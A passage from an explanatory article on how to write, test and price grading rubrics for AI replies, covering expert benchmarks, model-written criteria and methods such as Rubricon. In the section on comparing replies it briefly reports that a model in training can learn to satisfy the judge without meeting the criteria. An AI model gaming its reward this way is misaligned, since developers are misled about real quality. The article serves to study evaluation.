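To test whether these faults can be detected, the researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks and made 720 damaged copies. Each copy had one kind of fault in a quarter, half or three quarters of its criteria. The ninth kind, faulty weights, was tested separately. For ungrounded verification, a language model rewrote criteria so that they still required a correct fact but left out the information needed to check it, much like changing "recommends 10 mg/kg" to "states the correct dose".

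Claude Opus 4.8 then read the 480 copies, each with half its criteria damaged, and the 60 original rubrics, and had to name the fault in each or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time. It didn't identify the fault in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria, and it recognized only 18% of the originals as sound. It caught every misaligned rubric, but about two thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned had a different fault or none.

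These results are a warning against asking a model to approve a rubric by reading it. However, the judge may have noticed that something was wrong with the ungrounded rubrics and chosen another label, such as subjective language. Some of the original rubrics may also have had real faults, and the experiment didn't test whether a model can spot a wrong dose.

A simple statistical classifier correctly identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged copies. It used 17 measurements, such as how relevant the criteria were to the task. Comparing it with the judge is unfair because the classifier also had the measurements from each undamaged original, which an author checking a new rubric wouldn't have. At least one measurement can also be misleading, because merging several criteria into one made the rubric look more relevant.

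### Trying the criterion on test replies

An author can learn more about a criterion by using it to grade a few replies whose correct verdicts are already known. Lin did this with sheets of official answers and blank sheets. For the criterion "recommends 0.4 mg of folic acid a day", five short replies are enough to expose the most common faults.

| Test reply | Right verdict | Likely cause of a different verdict |
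|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, 0.4 mg a day | met | The criterion conflicts with its source |
| 400 micrograms a day | met | The criterion is too narrow |
| 400 mg a day | not met | The judge compares only the digits |
| "Folic acid is important before pregnancy" | not met | The judge checks only the topic |
| An empty reply | not met | The criterion rewards the absence of something |

In each case, the judge may also have misread the reply. If stating the accepted units doesn't change the verdict, the judge is probably at fault. Many questions have more than one good answer, so the test should include a second good answer written by someone who hasn't seen the rubric.

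If a criterion copies an error from the reference answer, testing the rubric on that answer won't reveal the error. For example, if both give an incorrect dose of 100 mg/kg, the reference answer passes and the rubric looks sound. Somebody has to compare the value with an independent source, such as the current drug label.

The author should also try to write a bad reply that gets full marks on the whole rubric. If a rubric offers five points for listing ten advantages and five for listing ten disadvantages, a reply can get full marks even if the items it lists are repetitive or irrelevant. Writing such a reply usually makes the missing requirement obvious.

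### Changing a reply to test one criterion

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a criterion improves replies. A language model writes a reply that meets every criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it breaks the one under test. Another model compares the two versions. If the edited version isn't worse, the criterion probably isn't needed.

This test can approve an unnecessary criterion. Suppose the question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. A model may break the criterion by deleting all the reasoning, which makes the reply worse. But a good reply could also break it by explaining in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

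Yang and colleagues therefore add a second test in the opposite direction. A model ignores the criterion and writes the best reply it can, such as the one-step explanation, then edits that reply to comply. If splitting the explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, they reject the criterion. They keep a criterion only if the compliant version wins both comparisons.

The second test should also catch criteria that are too narrow. Suppose a question asks for any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the criterion accepts only L'Huillier. Replacing her name with a non-winner's makes the reply worse, so the criterion passes the first test. But a strong reply that doesn't meet the criterion could name Krausz, who also won, and changing his name to hers wouldn't improve it, so the criterion fails the second test.

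In one experiment, language models identified the better of two rubrics much more often by comparing replies written to satisfy each one than by reading the rubrics. Another model had created the worse version by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% when it compared replies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 15% and 76% of the time, respectively.

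Yang and colleagues also used the tests to build rubrics one criterion at a time. They measured how often the finished rubrics picked the better of two replies, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt did so 71.1% of the time, compared with 76.1% for rubrics built with only the first test, 77.3% with only the second, and 79.2% with both.

Their mathematical argument for comparing replies instead of training a model on each rubric treats the value of a rubric as

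average quality of the original model's replies that meet every criterion

This equals the average quality after training if training makes the model meet every criterion and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Real training doesn't fit these assumptions exactly. As experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed, a model can learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria, and comparing a few well-written replies won't reveal that.

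The method also depends on the model that compares the replies, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this model may misjudge replies it can't verify. If a criterion states a medical fact, a clinician or a model with the relevant source should compare the replies.

### Failing the most important criterion

One more calculation can expose faulty weights. The author assumes that a reply fails one essential criterion and meets all the others, and works out how much of the score remains. With only positive weights, this is

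share of the score kept = 1 − (weight of the failed criterion / total weight)

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. A faulty rubric gives one point for the right recommendation and five each for the filename, a reported figure and clear headings. A memo with the wrong recommendation can score 15/16, or 94%. In the corrected rubric, the recommendation is worth five points, the figure three and the filename one, so a memo with that mistake can score at most 4/9, or 44%.

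The study also compared the weights in the 60 expert rubrics with judgements of which criteria were essential. Twelve rubrics could not be scored because every criterion got the same rating. In 10 of the other 48, criteria with larger weights tended to be less essential.

The "expert panel" behind these judgements was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists for each task. Some of the ten rubrics may therefore reflect the model's mistakes rather than the rubric writers', and a slightly negative correlation in a short rubric could be due to chance. The calculation for a single rubric is more useful to a rubric writer, because the writer can decide which requirement is essential without the panel.

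## Who can write these criteria, and what does it cost?

Most of the work of writing a specific rubric is research. Anyone can write "discusses dosing" in a few seconds, but to write "recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours", the author has to answer the question first and then find out which other doses, units and schedules are also right. To write negative criteria, the author also has to find out which errors are likely.

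It is easy to write a criterion that describes the case in detail but leaves out the answer. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) presents one criterion as specifying exactly what to do, but it only requires guidance on acetaminophen dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg and doesn't give the dose.

When a criterion states the dose, its writer has to know it only once, whereas a grader with a vague criterion has to know it for every reply. PRBench, a finance and law benchmark, suggests that marking then takes little expertise. Akyürek and colleagues had experts and language models mark replies to 101 of its tasks. Agreement between two experts, measured by macro F1, was 0.81. GPT-4.1 and the smaller o4-mini both agreed with the experts at 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.77. The test didn't include vaguer criteria, so we can't tell how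 much the stated answers contributed to this agreement.

### When the extra work pays for itself

Let A be the extra cost of writing the answers into a rubric, and s the saving on each reply that a judge later marks with it. The author's work pays for itself after

A / s replies

The amounts in this example are illustrative. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour spends three extra hours on a question, so A is $300. A judge then marks each reply for 2 cents. The table compares these costs with those of marking by a vague rubric.

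| Marking without the stated answers | Saving per reply | Replies to break even |
|---|---|---|
| An expert spends 12 minutes on each reply | $19.98 | 15 |
| An expensive model charges 12 cents and makes no extra errors | $0.10 | 3,000 |
| The same model makes one extra error in every ten replies, at $5 each | $0.60 | 500 |
| The same, at $100 each | $10.10 | 30 |

If the alternative is having an expert grade every reply, writing criteria for a benchmark soon saves work. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models and ran each evaluation three times, so each question needed 60 gradings. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* training experiments, the judge graded 16 replies each time a question came up, so one pass through the questions would be enough to make up for the work of writing the criteria.

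If a model would have done the marking anyway, saving on its fees is a poor reason to hire an expert. Reaching 3,000 replies would take almost 190 passes at 16 replies each. The case for hiring an expert then rests on accuracy, and whether it holds depends mostly on how much an error costs. Five dollars might cover the staff time spent chasing a false result, but an error that teaches a model to recommend overdoses could cost far more than $100.

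Criteria cost more when the correct answer changes. If the expert needs an hour to update them for a new guideline, that adds $100, or five more replies in the first row and 1,000 in the second.

### How the expert benchmarks came about

The best-known expert rubrics differ a good deal in who wrote them. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognize the kind of problem a workplace situation presents, such as a takeover offer whose tight deadline reveals what the buyer thinks the company is worth. ResearchRubrics is the set of research requests from the earlier comparison of judges with human annotators.

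| Benchmark | Authors of the criteria | Questions | Criteria per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Hundreds of physicians | 5,000 | About 10 on average |
| PRBench | 182 finance and law professionals | 1,100 | 10 to 30 |
| ResearchRubrics | People with a strong science or engineering background | 101 | 20 to 43 |
| KWBench | Language models, working from practitioners' notes, with a final selection by Maloo | 223 | 15 |

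The lawyers who wrote for PRBench all had a law degree. The finance writers needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years of experience. Both groups also had to pass a CV check and an assessment, and they wrote only about topics in their own field. A second expert edited each draft and sent the writer feedback, and reviewers checked a random sample by hand.

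If the 93.9% agreement in the final independent review holds for all 19,356 criteria, experts would dispute nearly 1,200 of them, or about one per question.

In ResearchRubrics, an "expert" is someone skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, not necessarily a specialist in the subject of the request. The writers picked subjects they were familiar with. One person drafted the request and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third independently reviewed the final version. Sharma and colleagues report a total of more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per request and 65 minutes per criterion.

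This figure overstates the time it takes to write a criterion because the total covers the whole benchmark, including the requests, the reviews and possibly the marking of the 303 reports. At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour, each request would cost about $2,800. A specialist might need less time because they would have less to look up.

These papers don't give enough information to work out the true cost. In their main accounts of how they built the benchmarks, Akyürek and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Maloo give no rates of pay, and only Sharma and colleagues give hours. Maloo doesn't say how many practitioners took part. The accounts also don't give separate times for finding the answer, writing the criterion and reviewing it, so we can't tell how much more a specific assertion costs than a topic mention.

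Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee specific criteria. *ProfBench* is a benchmark of expert tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Tkachenko and colleagues used it to test their own rubrics but left out the chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were sometimes vague or hedged, and inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. Experts may leave the answer out of a criterion because it seems obvious to them.

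### When a model writes the criteria

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, but it needs the correct answer too. Without the right dose, it may write a vague criterion such as "states the appropriate dose" or, worse, a specific but wrong one such as "recommends 100 mg/kg". The criterion that required a probability of 0.0% for ivermectin was an error of the second kind.

Telling the model to be specific doesn't give it more information and may turn vague criteria into wrong ones. It makes sense to let the model mark a value as unknown so an expert can fill it in.

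*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse judges do with criteria they write themselves. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of replies with a known human preference. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the points both annotators agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria. The table shows how often five of the seven judges tested picked the better reply.

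| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

For all seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria than with criteria the judge wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini with a human-written rubric easily beat Gemini 3 Pro with one it wrote itself, although Gemini is a far stronger model.

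Giving the models more attempts at writing a rubric made little difference. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and repeatedly revising its rubric didn't help either. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two randomly chosen human-written criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse reply is much longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why, without a rubric, some judges picked the better reply less than half the time.

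Many of the models' mistakes were also about what to require of a reply, and had little to do with factual knowledge. One user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will come to in savings but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a reply that invents a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

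In another case, a user wants code that converts any SQL database query into the format of MongoDB, a different kind of database. The annotators required the reply to admit that no program could handle all cases. The model's criteria instead required the code to handle all cases and to use a particular library that the user had never mentioned. These criteria were specific, but a reply that honestly admitted the limitation would fail them.

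Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human-written ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The researchers call the second figure the hallucination rate, which is a little harsh, since a criterion can be true and useful even if the annotators left it out.

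### Giving the model the answer first

If the model doesn't know the answer, an expert can supply it and let the model write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, with rubrics from different sources, and scoring it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| A model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
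| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When the model had a reference answer, its rubrics did about as well as the physicians'. Its 1.1-point lead is too small to show that its rubrics were better. In a related test without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, so a more capable author can partly make up for not having a reference answer.

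Reference answers help less in writing criteria about common errors, since a correct answer doesn't show how people go wrong. In another comparison, removing all such criteria left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter, which often takes human intuition and experience in the field. An expert who supplies the answer should therefore also list a few common errors.

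The reference also has to be good. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written replies don't score highly on the rubrics its physicians wrote, and treated the replies only as examples. Skalnes and colleagues compared those replies with deliberately poor ones, and the human reply scored higher on the physicians' criteria only about 60% of the time. A rubric that a model derives from one of these human replies will probably lack some of what the physicians wanted.

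A model can also look up the facts before it writes the criteria. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.3 70B. The model turns the user's question into three to five searches of trusted medical websites and combines the top results into one summary. It splits the summary into single facts and separately lists what the user seems to need, including missing details that the reply should ask about. It then drafts the criteria, compares them with both lists, fills the gaps and removes anything unsupported.

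They tested the system on 254 HealthBench conversations and measured the share of the physicians' requirements that followed from the generated rubric. The last column shows the share of generated requirements that followed from the physicians' rubric.

| Source of the rubric | Physicians' requirements covered | Generated requirements that physicians also had |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 4.2% | 28.6% |
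| Llama 3.3 70B in one step | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o in one step | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the full system | 50.2% | 29.2% |

The system did much better than Llama alone and also beat GPT-4o, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a newer model might have done better in one step. It still missed about half of the physicians' requirements. Roughly 70% of its own requirements had no counterpart in the physicians' rubrics, and the figures don't show how many of these were useful rather than irrelevant or wrong.

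Medical facts may not explain most of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that lists the user's needs, coverage fell by 14.6 points. When they instead removed the step that splits the evidence into facts, it fell by only 0.4 points, and by 5.2 on a Chinese medical benchmark. But the list of needs also drew on the retrieved summary, so removing that list may have removed some medical content too.

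A harder test used pairs of replies identical except for one clinical change, such as a missing warning sign or a less urgent recommendation. With the system's rubrics, the judge scored the sound reply higher in 38.2% of pairs, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o's rubrics and 18.5% with no rubric. Nearly all the other pairs tied. In most of those, the rubric probably had no criterion for the changed point, though an author who had predicted the error could have written one.

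The system takes about 43 seconds and six model calls per question, far less time than an expert needs. But when Chen and colleagues used rubrics as instructions for revising replies, the physicians' rubrics raised scores by 15.2 points, compared with 9.2 for the system's. The comparison favored the physicians' rubrics, because their criteria also determined the final scores.

### Testing drafts on strong and weak replies

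*Rubricon*, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, checks its criteria against actual replies. It first collects five replies from a strong model and three from a weak one, and drafts five separate rubrics. For each criterion it then calculates

edge = share of strong replies that pass − share of weak replies that pass

If four of the five strong replies and one of the three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. *Rubricon* keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria to it in four steps. It takes useful ones from the rejected drafts, checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the question, looks for faults in deliberately bad replies, and looks for omissions in replies written to satisfy the whole rubric. It then removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive reply could meet. The process of adding and removing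 criteria can then be repeated.

To test the generated rubric, Tkachenko and colleagues used it and the experts' rubric to rank replies from eight other models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rubrics gave the same order, and 0 means the orders were unrelated. The team compared *Rubricon* with Shen and colleagues' splitting method and with a coding agent that could choose its own procedure. ACE is a benchmark of everyday consumer questions.

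| Benchmark | Coding agent | Shen and colleagues' method | *Rubricon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 0.283 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| ACE | 0.333 | 0.316 | 0.385 |
| PRBench | 0.363 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 0.294 | 0.365 | 0.388 |

*Rubricon* did best on all four, though its lead on ProfBench, with only 28 questions, is well within the margin of error. The average correlation rose from 0.359 for a first draft to 0.408 after one round of adding and removing criteria, and to 0.428 after two. That is still far from 1, but we don't know what a realistic maximum would be because the paper doesn't compare two experts' rubrics for the same question. On the hard pairs from RubricBench, *Rubricon* picked the better reply only 59.8% of the time, even though the test left out pairs with close scores.

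Filtering criteria by edge relies on the strong model being right more often than the weak one. Suppose the right dose is 10 mg/kg, but a misconception leads four of the five strong replies to give 15, while two of the three weak replies give 10. The criterion "recommends 10 mg/kg" then has an edge of 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47, and *Rubricon* removes it. The false criterion "recommends 15 mg/kg" has a high edge and stays. Such cases may be rare, but an expert's knowledge would be most valuable in them.

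Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. They expect this to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch, but they didn't time any experts in their main experiments.

### What model-written criteria leave out

Most of these studies compare the wording of two rubrics or the scores they produce, and both methods can mislead. Skalnes and colleagues found that the measured overlap between model-written and physicians' criteria fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they counted a match only if one criterion logically implied the other. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, compares criteria by shared words and by embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). These measures may miss differences in dose, since "recommends 10 mg/kg" and "recommends 100 mg/kg" differ by one character.

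Skalnes and colleagues instead edit a reply until it meets every criterion in the model-written rubric, and then check whether it meets more of the physicians' criteria. They calculate the gain as

(physicians' criteria met after the edit − met before) / physicians' criteria not met before

If a reply meets four of the physicians' ten criteria before the edit and five afterwards, the gain is 1/6, or 17%, because six criteria were unmet before the edit. An edit can also make the reply fail criteria it used to meet, so the gain can be negative.

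The experiment used 105 HealthBench questions, none from the benchmark's hardest set. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the replies, and Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics. Meeting all of Opus 5's criteria produced a gain of 11%. The gains from meeting all of Qwen's or DeepSeek's criteria were not significantly different from zero. A developer who trained a strong model on Qwen's or DeepSeek's rubrics could see its reward rise without any benefit that a physician would recognize.

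Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra changed its replies to fail every model-written criterion, the edited replies failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written rubrics may be good enough to detect when a system gets worse. However, a reply that fails a whole rubric must be very poor, and it would score badly by almost any sensible standard.

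Edits for single criteria show the same pattern with smaller changes. When an edit made a reply meet a model-written criterion it had missed, the reply newly met none of the physicians' criteria in 82% to 87% of cases. When an edit made a reply fail a model-written criterion it had met, its results on the physicians' rubric were unaffected in only 47% to 57% of cases.

One explanation is that models and physicians both write criteria for the obvious parts of a good reply, which GPT-5.6 Terra already includes. The parts it leaves out are often missing from other models' criteria too. Gunjal and colleagues may have seen larger benefits because they trained a small, older model, which could still learn a lot from a stronger one. The pattern may not hold for every model. In further tests, replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 didn't show the same difference between improving and getting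 worse.

### Dividing the work

A rubric can contain experts' knowledge even if they don't write every criterion. For KWBench, practitioners talked through each situation, including what they would notice first and which mistakes they would expect. Maloo turned these conversations into notes, with an average of 12.2 important signals and 8.3 common errors per task. At least three language models then drafted criteria from the notes, and Maloo chose the best. He considered a rubric too easy if a reply that made the predicted errors could still meet the essential criteria.

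In one task, a manager wants a performance plan for a difficult engineer who has sued a previous employer. The notes show that the plan may end up as evidence in court. One criterion therefore requires goals that the engineer can achieve alone, because he could blame his colleagues if they missed a shared goal. A language model would be unlikely to come up with this criterion from the request alone. All the leading models that Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

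They scored zero because KWBench gives no points to a reply that fails any of a task's essential criteria. Each task has about five. If the author got one of these wrong, every correct reply would score zero, and the question would look very hard. The practitioners confirmed that the situations and the reasoning were realistic, but Maloo doesn't report that they checked the final criteria, and he gives no agreement figure like PRBench's 93.9%.

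Sharma and colleagues used no model drafts because they worried about anchoring, the tendency of reviewers to accept a draft's assumptions and overlook what it leaves out. Experts can reduce this risk by writing down the answer and the likely errors before they see any draft, as the practitioners did for KWBench, so that they have something to compare the draft with.

Full expert review may still be too expensive for training data. The medical set that Gunjal and colleagues released has 154,808 criteria. Even if each took only a minute to check, the whole set would take about 2,580 hours, almost as long as it took to build ResearchRubrics. Checking only the 47,584 criteria labelled essential would take about 790 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would take less than seven hours and estimate the share of faulty criteria to within about five percentage points, but nearly all the faulty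 ones would remain in the set.
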